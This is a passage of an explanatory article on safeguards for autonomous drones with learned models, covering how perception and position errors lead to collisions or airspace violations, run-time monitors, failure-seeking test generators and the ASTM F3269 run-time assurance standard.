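# Safety mechanisms for autonomous drones that use learned models: human override, geofencing and run-time safeguards

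## How an autonomous drone flies and where learned models sit in it

A drone, or unmanned aircraft, has no pilot on board. (An "unmanned aircraft system" also includes the ground station and radio link.) People still fly many drones by remote control. An autonomous drone steers itself along a route, using software that corrects its course hundreds of times a second. Programmers wrote most of that software as explicit rules, but a growing share consists of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. One example is a neural network trained on thousands of labelled pictures to find power lines in camera images. Engineers train networks for this job because nobody knows how to write good rules for it. For much the same reason, nobody can say in advance exactly when such a network will be wrong. A wrong output can make the drone crash or fly into airspace where it endangers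 others. Engineers and regulators have put safeguards around learned components, and how those safeguards work depends a good deal on where in the software the components sit.

### One delivery flight, stage by stage

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone is one example of an autonomous drone. *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2026), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) environmental review of six new delivery sites in Florida, describes its typical flight. The drone weighs about 35 kg and carries a parcel of up to 2.3 kg. It takes off from a fenced site and follows a predefined route, roughly 55 to 115 metres above the ground and at up to 117 km/h. At the delivery address it descends, drops the parcel from about 4 metres and climbs away. The flight goes beyond visual line of sight, meaning that nobody on the ground can follow the drone with the naked eye. Amazon's flight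 code is proprietary, but PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, shows what kinds of software such a flight needs.

Route planning comes first. Before takeoff, Amazon's planning software "assigns, deconflicts, and routes each flight", according to an appendix to another FAA assessment. Deconflicting flights means keeping their planned paths from meeting. This planning is a search over maps and timetables, which suits conventional code.

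In flight, the drone relies on data from its sensors. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures acceleration and rotation, a satellite navigation (GNSS) receiver calculates position from GPS and similar systems, and cameras capture the surroundings. Most IMU drivers in PX4 sample 1,000 times a second and publish results 250 times a second.

None of these sensors is good enough alone. Satellite fixes arrive slowly and can jump by metres, while the IMU is fast and smooth but its errors pile up. A program called the estimator therefore combines them into one state: position, velocity and attitude (the drone's tilt and heading). The usual method is the Kalman filter, which is conventional code. From the last state and the measured acceleration it predicts the present state $\hat{x}^-$, computes the reading $h(\hat{x}^-)$ that a sensor should give there, and corrects the prediction with the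 actual reading $z$:

$$\hat{x} = \hat{x}^- + K\,(z - h(\hat{x}^-))$$

The term in brackets is the "innovation", the difference between the measured and expected values. The gain $K$ is small when the sensor is noisy and larger when the prediction is less certain than the measurement. Learned components increasingly supply one of the readings, such as a position fix from camera images where satellite signals are poor.

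Learned models are best suited to obstacle perception, the stage that turns images into something a planner can use, such as the distance to each surface or the outline of a person. The MK30 automatically cancels a delivery if someone comes within about 5 metres of the drop point, so it needs an onboard system that detects people. Handwritten rules for recognising a person in any clothing and any light never worked well, and trained networks do much better.

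Path planning then adjusts the route to account for what the sensors have detected. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the PX4 autopilot does this. PX4 issues a stream of desired waypoints, each with three coordinates and a heading, and ignores obstacles when computing them. A separate module, PX4-Avoidance, checks the waypoints against data from cameras and distance sensors and replaces any that would bring the drone too close to an obstacle. Planners like this usually don't use learned models, though research groups now train neural networks for the task.

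The last stage is flight control, which drives the motors. A position controller compares the desired position with the estimated one and outputs a tilt and a thrust. Further control loops turn the tilt into turning forces, and a "mixer" translates those into a command for each motor. Conventional code has done all this for decades, but PX4's *Neural Networks* page documents an optional, still experimental module that replaces the whole chain, from position controller to mixer, with a neural network. The network takes 15 numbers (position error, orientation, linear and angular velocity) and outputs four motor forces. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) provides the code so that anyone can run such a controller on ordinary drone hardware.

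### A learned part in a pipeline, or one policy from end to end

In one common design, a learned perception network passes its output, such as a map of distances, to a conventional planner. If the network misses a wire, the planner may route the drone through it. But other software can also read the network's output and compare it with data from a second sensor before the drone acts on it.

The alternative is an end-to-end policy, a single network that maps camera images directly to control commands. *SkyDreamer* (2025) presents one for racing drones. Earlier end-to-end systems did part of their computing off the drone and flew with deliberately limited power. End-to-end training can tune perception, state estimation and control together, without an engineer deciding in advance what each stage passes to the next. However, it leaves a monitor fewer intermediate quantities to inspect. Designers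 can train the network to output its position estimate as well, but that estimate is also learned.

Many systems fall between the two. The racing drone MonoRace, from Delft University of Technology, uses learned networks for the first and last steps and conventional code in between (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026, *MonoRace*). The first network marks the pixels that belong to a racing gate. Handwritten code then finds the gate's corners, discards implausible ones and computes the drone's position by geometry, and a Kalman filter combines the result with IMU data. The second network converts the estimated state into motor commands 500 times a second. The team trained it in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score to maximise.

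The conventional middle stage proved useful. In hard turns the accelerometer hit its limit of 16 g and returned wildly wrong values, and the drone crashed. The team added a rule that replaces the measured acceleration with the prediction of a physical model of the drone when the two differ too much. One controller completed two of four flights without the rule and three of three with it, though these samples are tiny. The rule needed an explicit estimate of motion to act on, and a network that runs from pixels to motors has fewer places to insert such a rule.

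### What learned flight can do today

Races against people give the clearest measure of how well learned models fly drones. Swift, from the University of Zurich, first beat champion-level pilots in 2022, on a laboratory track. In April 2025 MonoRace beat three human world champions in an independently organised knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. It used one camera and no outside tracking, and reached 28 metres per second on that track. *Science Robotics* published the work in October 2026, as DeGeurin reported in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (2026). *On Your Own* (2025) describes another drone that was competitive with a champion pilot, using a stereo camera and no outside tracking. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, raced three learned drones at once against a five-time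 Swiss champion. The drones completed 92% of the race distance on average and the champion 58%, although a motion-capture system gave the drones everyone's position. People still win some races. In January 2026 the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat an AI drone in a best-of-nine final, according to Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. Bernama reported that the AI drone lost the deciding race when it struck a gate and failed to recover.

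So speed and agility are no longer the obstacle. Reliability is harder to judge from races. MonoRace's most dependable controller completed 38 of 43 flights, and Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the failures to hardware or development work. At that rate, a delivery site launching 1,000 flights a day would have more than 100 failures daily. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a racing drone is built to fly at its limits, but it gives some idea of how much more reliable a delivery service over people's houses would need to be.

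### The two harms

The first harm is collision with the ground, an obstacle, a person or another aircraft. At full weight and top cruising speed, the MK30 has about 20 kilojoules of kinetic energy, as much as it would gain in a fall from 54 metres. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (Afman, Ciarletta and colleagues, 2018) argues that because nobody is on board, a drone should be "safe-to-crash", meaning that it may destroy itself as long as it does not hit people on the ground. This goal is sensible for a crash onto a field or a rooftop, but it leaves out the passengers of any aircraft the drone might hit.

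The second harm is entry into hazardous or forbidden airspace, such as the approach to an airport or the area around a stadium or military base. Even if the drone hits nothing, it disrupts air traffic, because pilots and controllers rely on that airspace being free of drones and have to stop or divert flights when it isn't. Violations are common. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the US National Football League recorded more than 2,800 drones in restricted airspace near its stadiums in the 2023 season, up from about a dozen in 2017. The count does not separate autonomous drones from those flown by a person.

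A drone can collide with something without entering forbidden airspace, and the reverse is also true. It can hit a wire that its network missed while flying where it is allowed to be. A bad position estimate can carry it across an airport boundary even though it is flying smoothly.

### Why a trained network does not fit the usual checks

Aviation authorities traditionally deal with software risk before the first flight. DO-178C, the guidance that developers of certified airborne software generally follow, starts from written requirements, such as a return home after 30 seconds without a radio link. Developers write code to meet each requirement and document which code meets which one. Testers base their tests on the same requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run. The worse the consequences of a failure, the more of this evidence the authority demands. The whole process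 relies on an inspector being able to compare a piece of code with a written requirement and see whether they match.

Little in a trained network can be checked against a written requirement. MonoRace's control network has only three layers of 64 neurons, but the connections between those layers alone contain more than 8,000 weights set by training, and no requirement corresponds to any one of them. Perception is even harder to check because the requirement itself is hard to write. "The pixels that belong to a gate" can be defined only by example, and MonoRace's examples were a training set with seven synthetic images for every real one. Measuring how much code the tests exercised does not help much either, since a single image runs through practically all of a network's code whether the answer is right or wrong.

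The remaining option is to test in bulk. Afman and colleagues observed that certification already relied on exhaustive simulation, which becomes prohibitively expensive as algorithms grow more complex. They worried most about algorithms that adapt in flight or behave unpredictably from run to run. A network whose weights stay fixed after training does neither, but exhaustive testing is still impractical because nobody can test every image a camera might record. Simulation can also leave out causes of failure. In Bahnam and colleagues' tests, simulated lap times closely matched real ones but simulated crash rates did not, because the simulator omitted the errors in vision-based position estimates.

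Small drones mostly avoid the full process. Khatiri and colleagues point out that the rules for them, such as the European drone classes, cover technical capabilities and operating limits and typically do not enforce the same depth of safety assessment. Conventional code does not guarantee a safe flight either. PX4-Avoidance flew into obstacles in some of the simulations that the same researchers designed to challenge it, although with conventional code an engineer can at least read the rule that produced the bad waypoint.

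One response is to limit the conditions in which the network is expected to work. An operational design domain specifies these conditions (weather, light, terrain, speed, traffic), so that testers only have to cover those. Racing drones show how performance can drop outside the domain. MonoRace had no means of detecting other drones, which did not matter in its duels with human pilots, but it flew into another team's drone when four AI drones shared the track. The policy that Geles and colleagues trained for four-drone races completed about 90% of the distance in simulated races of four and 56% in races of eight. A delivery drone can leave its domain mid-flight, for instance when fog comes in, and the network will keep producing outputs that look much like the good ones.

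### The safeguards, and the idea behind them

Drones therefore need mechanisms that catch errors during flight. In run-time assurance, trusted software monitors an untrusted function and takes over when that function misbehaves. A safety filter sits between a controller and the aircraft and changes the controller's commands or inputs only as far as safety requires. A geofence is a virtual boundary that the drone's software enforces or warns about. Detect-and-avoid systems sense other aircraft and manoeuvre to stay clear of them. Human override is any command by which a person stops, redirects or takes over a drone that is flying itself. Emergency procedures are used when normal flight cannot continue, and range from an automatic landing after the radio link fails to a deliberate shutdown of the motors.

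The claim to test is that these safeguards limit the damage a wrong model can do while people stay in charge. Either part could be wrong, but it is harder to take for granted that people stay in charge. Khatiri and colleagues write that commercial drones legally need a human pilot who monitors the flight and stands ready to take control. The FAA's proposed Part 108, a rule for routine flights beyond visual line of sight, would reorganise that role. As CSIS describes the proposal, each operator would employ supervisors responsible for overall safety and "flight coordinators" who monitor individual flights. The final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

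Amazon plans a thousand flights a day from each of its Florida sites between 6 a.m. and 10:30 p.m., or about one launch a minute. The farthest addresses are six minutes each way at full speed, so a site could have a dozen drones in the air at once. People's control over them will depend on how many flights each coordinator monitors and how many seconds the coordinator has to act when a model makes a mistake.

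## How a learned model's error leads to a collision or an airspace violation

A wrong output from a network does no harm on its own. The planner has to accept it, the controller has to follow the resulting path, and the drone has to run out of room before anything corrects the mistake. Room mostly means stopping distance. A drone at speed $v$ that can brake at a rate $a$ needs

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} + s$$

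to stop, where $s$ is a safety margin. Malleo and Ebeido (2026), in *Omnidirectional Solid-State mmWave Radar Perception for UAV Power Line Collision Avoidance*, use this formula to decide when their drone must brake for a power line. With an assumed braking rate of 5 m/s² and no margin, a drone at 10 m/s needs 10 metres, and Amazon's MK30 at its top speed of 117 km/h needs about 106. A perception error becomes dangerous when it lasts until the obstacle is closer than that.

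### Missed obstacles

Suppose a network that estimates distances gives a cable's pixels the distance of the trees behind it. The planner then treats the space in front of the trees as open and plots a straight path through it, which the controller follows into the cable. Every stage after the network works as designed, so none of them raises an alarm.

Cables are hard to detect because they look very thin in the image. An object of width $w$ at distance $D$ appears about $fw/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels (640 for an image 1,280 pixels wide that spans 90 degrees). With this camera, a cable 1 cm thick appears about a third of a pixel wide at 20 metres and just over one pixel wide at 5 metres.

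Measured detection rates are accordingly low. Fathi (2026), in *Early-Fusion Cue Analysis for Thin-Obstacle Semantic Segmentation in UAV Navigation*, trained four kinds of network to label obstacles in images from simulated drone flights. Fathi scored them by intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that the prediction and the true outline share, divided by the number that either covers. For ultra-thin obstacles such as wires, the score averaged 0.08 out of 1 with colour images, and 0.12 when the network also received the distance to each pixel. For thicker structures such as poles, it was 0.21 and 0.24. Small position errors lower the score sharply for thin obstacles. A prediction one pixel to the side of a one-pixel wire scores zero, though it might still be good enough for a planner. Fathi also shrank the images from 1,280 by 720 pixels to 256 by 256, which removes much of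 a wire before the network processes them.

*UCorr* (Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk, 2025) used larger images and compared each frame with the previous one, because nearby objects shift more between frames than distant ones. The network found 60% of wire pixels, while a classic edge detector found 22%. Its estimates of the distance to a wire were off by 56% on average, so a wire 10 metres away might be placed at about 4 or 16 metres. The 60% figure doesn't show whether the network found part of every wire or missed some wires entirely, which would be much worse for a planner.

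Both studies used simulated images from the DDOS dataset. According to *DDOS* (2024), the dataset was built because existing training data poorly represented wires and bad weather. The result with added distance data is probably better than real sensors would give, because the simulator supplies a distance for every wire pixel and real sensors often don't. In *Skyshield*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) pointed several sensors at a steel wire 0.86 mm thick and a kite string 0.33 mm thick. A depth camera and a lidar (a laser scanner) missed both completely, and a high-resolution colour camera recorded only faint traces. An event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole images, detected both.

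Other sensors help with thicker obstacles. Malleo and Ebeido's forward radar typically detected real power lines, with conductors 10 to 20 mm thick, from more than 10 metres away, which was far enough to avoid them at about 10 m/s. In *Saranga* (2026), a palm-sized drone that used ultrasound and a network to clean up the echoes got past thin poles in 81% of 21 trials. These ranges suit slow flight near the ground, where a delivery drone meets most wires, but they are far shorter than the stopping distance at cruising speed.

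Misses like these cause crashes. In the 16 forest flights described in *Towards autonomous photogrammetric forest inventory using a lightweight under-canopy robotic drone* (2025), late detection of thin, dry spruce branches caused every emergency stop, and one drone crashed into such a branch. A report from CHIRP, a British programme for confidential safety reports, describes a drone lost in a gorge after its obstacle sensors failed to detect fine branches, and also lists the pilot's over-reliance on obstacle avoidance as a contributing factor. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) describes a drone that hit power lines and a garage near Detroit, though federal investigators have not yet established why.

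Glass is difficult to detect because a camera records whatever lies behind it, and a depth sensor may return no distance, which leaves a hole in the map that a poorly designed planner treats as free space. *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (Hopkins, Murali and colleagues, 2025) detects the bright reflections that glass produces and fills the surrounding hole with their distance. *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025) instead proposes deliberate contact with possible glass, which only makes sense for a small drone that can survive a bump. Crane booms are difficult to avoid because they are slender, can reach a delivery drone's cruising height, and move, so a day-old map doesn't show their current position.

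A safeguard can act when the depth map has a hole, when an obstacle is detected too late for the drone to stop before reaching it, or when a second type of sensor picks up an echo where the camera network reports open space. If the network misses a wire and no other sensor covers that direction, there is no sign of the error for a safeguard to act on.

### False obstacles and false ground

A model can also make the opposite error and detect an obstacle that isn't there. Only 25% of the pixels that Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk's network marked as wire were wire. This is partly because they counted each wire pixel 20 times as heavily in training, which makes the network mark doubtful pixels as wire too. They chose this weighting because wire pixels are so rare that a network could miss them all and still be right almost everywhere.

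A false obstacle is harmless if the drone can stop and check again, but swerving to avoid it may take the drone towards a real obstacle outside the camera's view or across an airspace boundary. Repeated false stops also drain the battery, and a drone with a low battery can reach fewer landing sites.

A false reading of the ground can be worse, because the drone uses its measured height to time when it slows its descent and switches off its motors. If rain or dust reflects a laser pulse just below the drone, the software may calculate a height near zero. Landing logic that relies on that reading alone can then stop the motors in mid-air. If the calculated height is too high, the drone descends too fast and hits the ground.

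These errors can usually be detected because they are physically implausible. A height that drops from 40 metres to zero in a tenth of a second implies a descent at 400 m/s, which readings from the accelerometer and air-pressure sensor will contradict. A false obstacle often vanishes in the next frame, so many systems wait for several detections in a row before they act. But waiting for three frames at ten per second takes 0.3 seconds, in which a drone flying at 10 m/s covers 3 metres that it might need for braking.

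### Conditions unlike the training data

Rain, glare, darkness and an unfamiliar city can each cause both kinds of error. A network learns patterns from its training images, such as those that distinguish wires from sky. Glare can hide those patterns, and a new city may have cables, roofs and street lamps that don't match them. The planner uses the resulting distance map as it would any other.

A change of viewpoint can be enough to make a learned model err. Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk tested Monodepth2, a well-known network for estimating distances, on drone images after training it on images taken from a car. It struggled, although both sets of images showed ordinary outdoor scenes.

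Some of these conditions can be measured without a learned model. Brightness, contrast, visibility reports, the time of day and the drone's location can all show that a flight has left its operational design domain. But a monitor can check only the conditions that someone listed in advance, which is the main reason for interest in more general warnings taken from the network itself.

### Confidence scores and out-of-distribution detectors

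The obvious candidate is the network's confidence score. A network that classifies objects computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and a standard formula turns these into numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The result only compares the classes with one another, although it looks like a probability. It doesn't measure whether the image resembles anything in the training set. With raw scores of 2 for "clear" and 0 for "obstacle", the confidence in "clear" is 88%. If odd lighting happens to double both scores, the confidence rises to 98% without any new information about the scene.

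Engineers can calibrate the scores so that, of all outputs with 90% confidence, about 90% are right. The adjustment depends on test images, though, and need not hold in conditions that those images lack, which is when a warning would be most useful. Training choices can distort the scores as well. If a pixel has a true probability $\eta$ of being wire and training gives wire pixels a weight $w$, an ideally trained network outputs

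$$q = \frac{w\eta}{w\eta + 1 - \eta}$$

With the 20-fold weight on wire pixels in *UCorr*, a pixel with a 5% chance of being wire gets a wire score of 51%. When the network misses a wire, it is usually highly confident that those pixels are sky, so there is no low confidence score to reveal the error.

An out-of-distribution detector estimates how far an input is from the training data. One method stores the internal features that the network computed for its training images. In flight, it measures the distance from the current image's features to the nearest stored ones and raises an alarm when that distance is too large. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies run-time monitors to vision-based landing, cites such nearest-neighbour methods among others. This kind of detector can catch fog or a strange landscape even when the network's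 confidence is high, and its designers don't need to list such conditions in advance.

The detector can still miss problems, though. A wire against a grey sky changes so few pixels that the image as a whole resembles the training data, so the detector raises no alarm when the network misses the wire. Conditions can also change so slowly that no single image stands out. For that reason, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls for checks on shifts in the data as a whole as well as on individual inputs, and for monitoring of sensor data, context and the model's response time.

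False alarms are the other difficulty. A detector that checks ten images a second and wrongly flags one in a thousand raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average, or about seven in a 12-minute delivery flight. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response. Many unfamiliar things, such as a newly painted roof, are also harmless.

Some researchers therefore add a model that judges whether something unusual is a hazard. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), a monitor for an autonomous air taxi receives a list of detected objects and looks for points along the route where the aircraft is likely to fail. Such a monitor could distinguish a painted roof from a crane over the landing site. But the list comes from the onboard perception software, so it omits any object the software missed.

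### A wrong position

A drone can also crash or cross a boundary because its estimate of its own position is wrong, even if it perceives obstacles perfectly and its controller has no faults. The controller keeps the estimated position on the route, so if the estimate is 60 metres too far west, the real drone flies 60 metres east of the route. If the route runs 50 metres west of an airport boundary, the drone flies 10 metres past the boundary while its software still shows a 50-metre margin. Any safeguard that uses the same position estimate will show the same false margin.

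Camera-based navigation is prone to drift because it often works by adding up small movements. An error of 1% of the distance flown, in a constant direction, amounts to 50 metres after 5 km. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a drone built to correct such drift. The drone passed all 22 gates in each of its three rounds of the main AI-only event in Abu Dhabi. A delivery drone flying over similar-looking roofs may have few landmarks as good for checking its position as race gates, which are in known places.

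An estimator can detect errors from its innovation, the gap between expected and actual readings. A sudden jump far beyond the normal noise suggests a faulty sensor or a wrong output from a position network, and the estimator can discard the reading. A steady error is harder to detect. If a learned position network is the only source of position and is wrong by the same 20 metres in every frame, the estimator gradually shifts its estimate by 20 metres, and the innovations return to normal after the initial warning. An error that grows slowly may never produce a warning. The error remains visible if the network's output is also compared with an independent source, such as satellite navigation or a map of known landmarks.

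Monitors can also check for unusual combinations of sensor readings and movements. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) presents a monitor for the ArduPilot autopilot that combines 44 rules, mined from data on the main phases of a mission, with a majority vote among five statistical models. In simulation, it detected over 99% of anomalies from heavy wind and various sensor faults. Its overall detection rate was lower, and an abrupt sensor failure in a simulator is easier to detect than a position estimate that drifts slowly but still looks plausible.

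### Hesitation between routes

A planner can fail even when no single output is clearly wrong. For example, a drone may approach two obstacles with a narrow gap between them. The planner picks the route to the left and turns the drone, but from the new view it rates the route to the right slightly better. It turns the drone back, and the left route looks better again. If the drone keeps moving slowly forward while this repeats, it eventually reaches a place where every route passes too close to something. A learned obstacle detector can cause the same switching when an obstacle appears in one frame and disappears in the next.

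Khatiri and colleagues tested whether such hesitation, which they call decision uncertainty, can predict unsafe flight. They simulated about 5,000 flights of the PX4-Avoidance module, placing box-shaped obstacles to make its task hard. The planner in these flights was conventional code. Three of the researchers independently labelled 731 flights as safe or unsafe and as certain or uncertain, and settled disagreements by majority vote. A flight counted as unsafe if the drone came within 1 metre of an obstacle, or within 3 metres on a path that looked likely to end in a collision.

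The team then built SUPERIALIST, a learned monitor that uses only the heading the planner commands. The simulated drone has a single forward-facing camera and must turn to look around, so hesitation shows up as repeated turning. SUPERIALIST is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input (25 headings over 5 seconds) and tries to rebuild it. The team trained it on flight segments well away from obstacles, so it rebuilds ordinary headings accurately and erratic ones badly. It raises an alarm when the average rebuilding error over four overlapping segments, or 12.5 seconds of flight, exceeds a threshold.

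The detector identified hesitation well. Between 90% and 96% of its alarms were correct, and it caught 84% to 93% of the uncertain flights. The results for the two sets of labelled flights show that predicting danger was harder.

| | More varied obstacle layouts (189 flights) | Layouts from an earlier study (542 flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe flights | 25 | 138 |
| Share of unsafe flights with hesitation | 64% | 89% |
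| Share of hesitant flights that were unsafe | 50% | 74% |
| Share of unsafe flights with an alarm | 52% | 87% |
| Share of alarms that came on unsafe flights | 43% | 74% |

The varied set probably better indicates how the monitor would perform in new situations, and there it missed 12 of 25 unsafe flights. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have classified 87% of the flights in that set correctly, against 85% for SUPERIALIST, but it would have missed all 25 unsafe ones. These results are also less reliable than the number of flights suggests, because the researchers ran each obstacle layout nine or ten times, so the 189 flights cover only 21 layouts.

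When the monitor did give a warning, the first alarm came on average 50 seconds (in the varied set) and 42 seconds (in the other) before the drone got within 1 metre of an obstacle. The drone was only about 3.5 metres away at the time, so the warning was long because the drone was hovering and searching slowly. This kind of monitor would miss a fast drone flying steadily towards a wire it has not detected, because the drone's commands would not be erratic. The simulations also had no wind and no moving obstacles. Even so, erratic commands are easy to monitor, because the safeguard needs no access to the planner's internals and can respond by making the drone stop and hover.

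### Searching for failures before the flight

Khatiri and colleagues relied on a program that generates difficult tests automatically, and such test generators have become a small research field. A generator places obstacles along a route, runs the simulation, measures how close the drone came to them and changes the layout to bring it closer. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) describes the first contest between test generators. Six new generators and an older one each got 200 simulations per route to make PX4-Avoidance crash or fly within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. They could place up to four boxes but had to leave a safe way through. Every generator succeeded on at least three of the six routes.

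Simulation takes time, and most layouts cause no trouble. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) first simulated 2,716 layouts randomly generated within sensible limits, and about 10% brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. They used the results to train a small network that predicts the closest distance from the layout. They then screened candidates with this network and simulated only the promising ones. Of these 900 simulations, 375 (42%) ended in a close pass, and in 73 others the drone failed to finish its route within 500 seconds. Under the contest's rules, the method would have come first in 2024 and 2025 and second in 2026.

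The 42% shows that dangerous layouts are common enough to find with a few hundred simulations. It does not measure how often the autopilot fails in normal use, because the method picks layouts that look difficult, and a close pass is not a crash. Developers can fix what the tests uncover, or use the flights to train a monitor, as Khatiri and colleagues did. However, the tests use stationary boxes, so they reveal little about wires, glass or glare. Shrinah and colleagues also found that varied layouts did not reliably lead to varied flight paths.

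Their screening network was also less accurate in unfamiliar conditions. It was trained on a route that crosses the obstacle area once, and its typical error on familiar data was 0.5 metres. The error rose to 0.71 metres on a new route with one crossing, and to 1.35 and 1.46 metres on routes with two and three crossings. In a test tool, such an error wastes some simulations, but a network with the same weakness in flight could misjudge a gap by the entire 1.5-metre margin.

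### Deliberate interference

People can also cause these errors on purpose. Jamming drowns out satellite signals with radio noise, and spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals that give a false position. Strong light can blind a camera, and certain visual patterns can make a network misread a scene. As with accidental errors, the drone can then miss an obstacle, react to a false one, or leave its permitted airspace while its software shows it on course.

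Warning signs are less reliable for attacks than for accidental faults, because an attacker who knows the checks can try to stay within their limits. A high detection rate for simulated sensor faults is therefore weak evidence that the checks will detect attacks. Jamming is fairly easy to notice because the signal quality collapses and position fixes stop. Spoofed signals may look healthy, so detecting them depends on noticing that the satellite-derived position disagrees with the accelerometer, the camera and the air-pressure sensor. The more independent those sensors are, the more of them an attacker has to deceive at once.

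## Run-time assurance: a trusted monitor that can take over from the learned model

Some of the errors described above leave signs that conventional software can detect, such as an impossible jump in height or a heading that keeps swinging back and forth. Run-time assurance lets that software act on them. While the learned model flies the drone, a safety monitor checks many times a second whether the drone is getting too close to a limit. If it is, control passes to a recovery function, which usually does something simple like braking or hovering. Engineers then have to prove that the monitor reacts in time and that the recovery works, rather than that the model is always right. This is a much smaller job as long as the monitor and the recovery function stay simple.

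### From Simplex to an aviation standard

The arrangement began in control engineering under the name "Simplex". Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to a 1998 proposal for safely upgrading control software while the system runs, and to Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using simplicity to control complexity". In Sha's design, a simple, thoroughly checked controller protects a higher-performing one that cannot be checked as thoroughly.

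NASA researchers applied the idea to small drones between 2015 and 2017, with separate monitors for terrain, airspace boundaries and forced landings. Hook and Skoog report in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that the FAA's reaction was "Eureka, You have found the golden ring for certifying autonomy". The standards organisation ASTM formed a working group to turn the concept into a standard, F3269, which it published in 2017. The current edition is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Manufacturers can use it to argue for approval, but each aviation authority decides what evidence it accepts.

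The standard divides the system into five parts.

| Part | Task | Example on a drone with a learned obstacle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the main job, without the usual aviation evidence behind it | The network and the planner that steer around obstacles |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data and passes on only what it can validate | Compares the height from satellite navigation with the height from air pressure |
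| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and selects the source of commands | Calculates whether the drone can still stop in time |
| Switch | Passes exactly one source's commands to the aircraft | Blocks the planner's commands and lets the braking commands through |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | Brakes and hovers |

The complex function can be something other than a learned model, such as a car component with years of good service but no aviation paperwork. The standard also allows a person to serve as the complex function or the recovery function.

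The monitor can watch the aircraft or the model. Watching the aircraft means checking quantities such as position, speed and height, which doesn't require knowing how the network works. A monitor that watches the model can react earlier, for instance by detecting a command for a dangerous tilt before the drone tilts. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) lists three places to watch a learned model: its inputs, its internal activity and its outputs. Out-of-distribution detectors cover the inputs and internal activity, and Khatiri and colleagues' SUPERIALIST covers one output, the commanded heading. But SUPERIALIST is a neural network, so it would be hard to qualify as a trusted component. It could still provide an extra warning alongside a conventional monitor.

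### Equal assurance and full coverage

The trusted parts must meet the assurance level that the complex function would have needed by itself. If that is level A, the most demanding, then the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet it, as Nagarajan and colleagues explain. The standard therefore requires the same rigour, but for code that engineers can inspect. The manufacturer can then retrain or replace the network after certification with little new paperwork.

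Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) warn in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. A network that errs constantly would keep the drone in recovery mode, and every intervention is another chance for the monitor to act too late.

The other central rule concerns coverage. Designers describe the complex function's intended range of operation in terms such as speed, field of view and sensor range. At every point in that range there must be a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and trigger a suitable recovery, and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If $M_i$ is the set of conditions that monitor $i$ covers and $R_j$ the set that recovery function $j$ covers, the system can cover at most

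$$\left(\bigcup_i M_i\right) \cap \left(\bigcup_j R_j\right)$$

Designers must either fill any gap in coverage or forbid flight in those conditions. Thick fog, for example, can create a gap because a laser-based monitor may detect nothing, even if the drone can still hover. A gale can also create one if the drone can't hold a hover, even though the monitor works.

A monitor that covers only one kind of harm can miss others. A drone with good collision monitoring could still fly into an airport's airspace. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses simulated cars to compare a Simplex monitor for the vehicle itself with a system that checks whether the mission remains feasible. The paper measures driving safety and also counts entries into restricted regions.

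### How early the monitor must act

The monitor has to intervene before the drone reaches a limit. The standard therefore separates the predefined bounds, which the drone must never cross, from the trigger threshold, at which the monitor intervenes. The gap between them must leave enough time for the drone to recover without crossing the bounds. ASTM's marked-up comparison of the two editions, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), includes the 2017 text's breakdown of that time. It takes time for sensor data to arrive, for the monitor and switch to decide, and for the recovery function to start, and then for the drone to carry out the manoeuvre.

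The braking distance given earlier, $v^2/(2a)$, follows from braking for $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, and it assumes that braking starts at once. During a total delay $t$, a drone flying straight at an obstacle keeps its speed and covers another $vt$. The monitor must therefore trigger while the obstacle is still at least this far away:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Solving for speed shows how fast a drone may fly if it can detect obstacles only within a distance $d$:

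$$v_{\max} = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}$$

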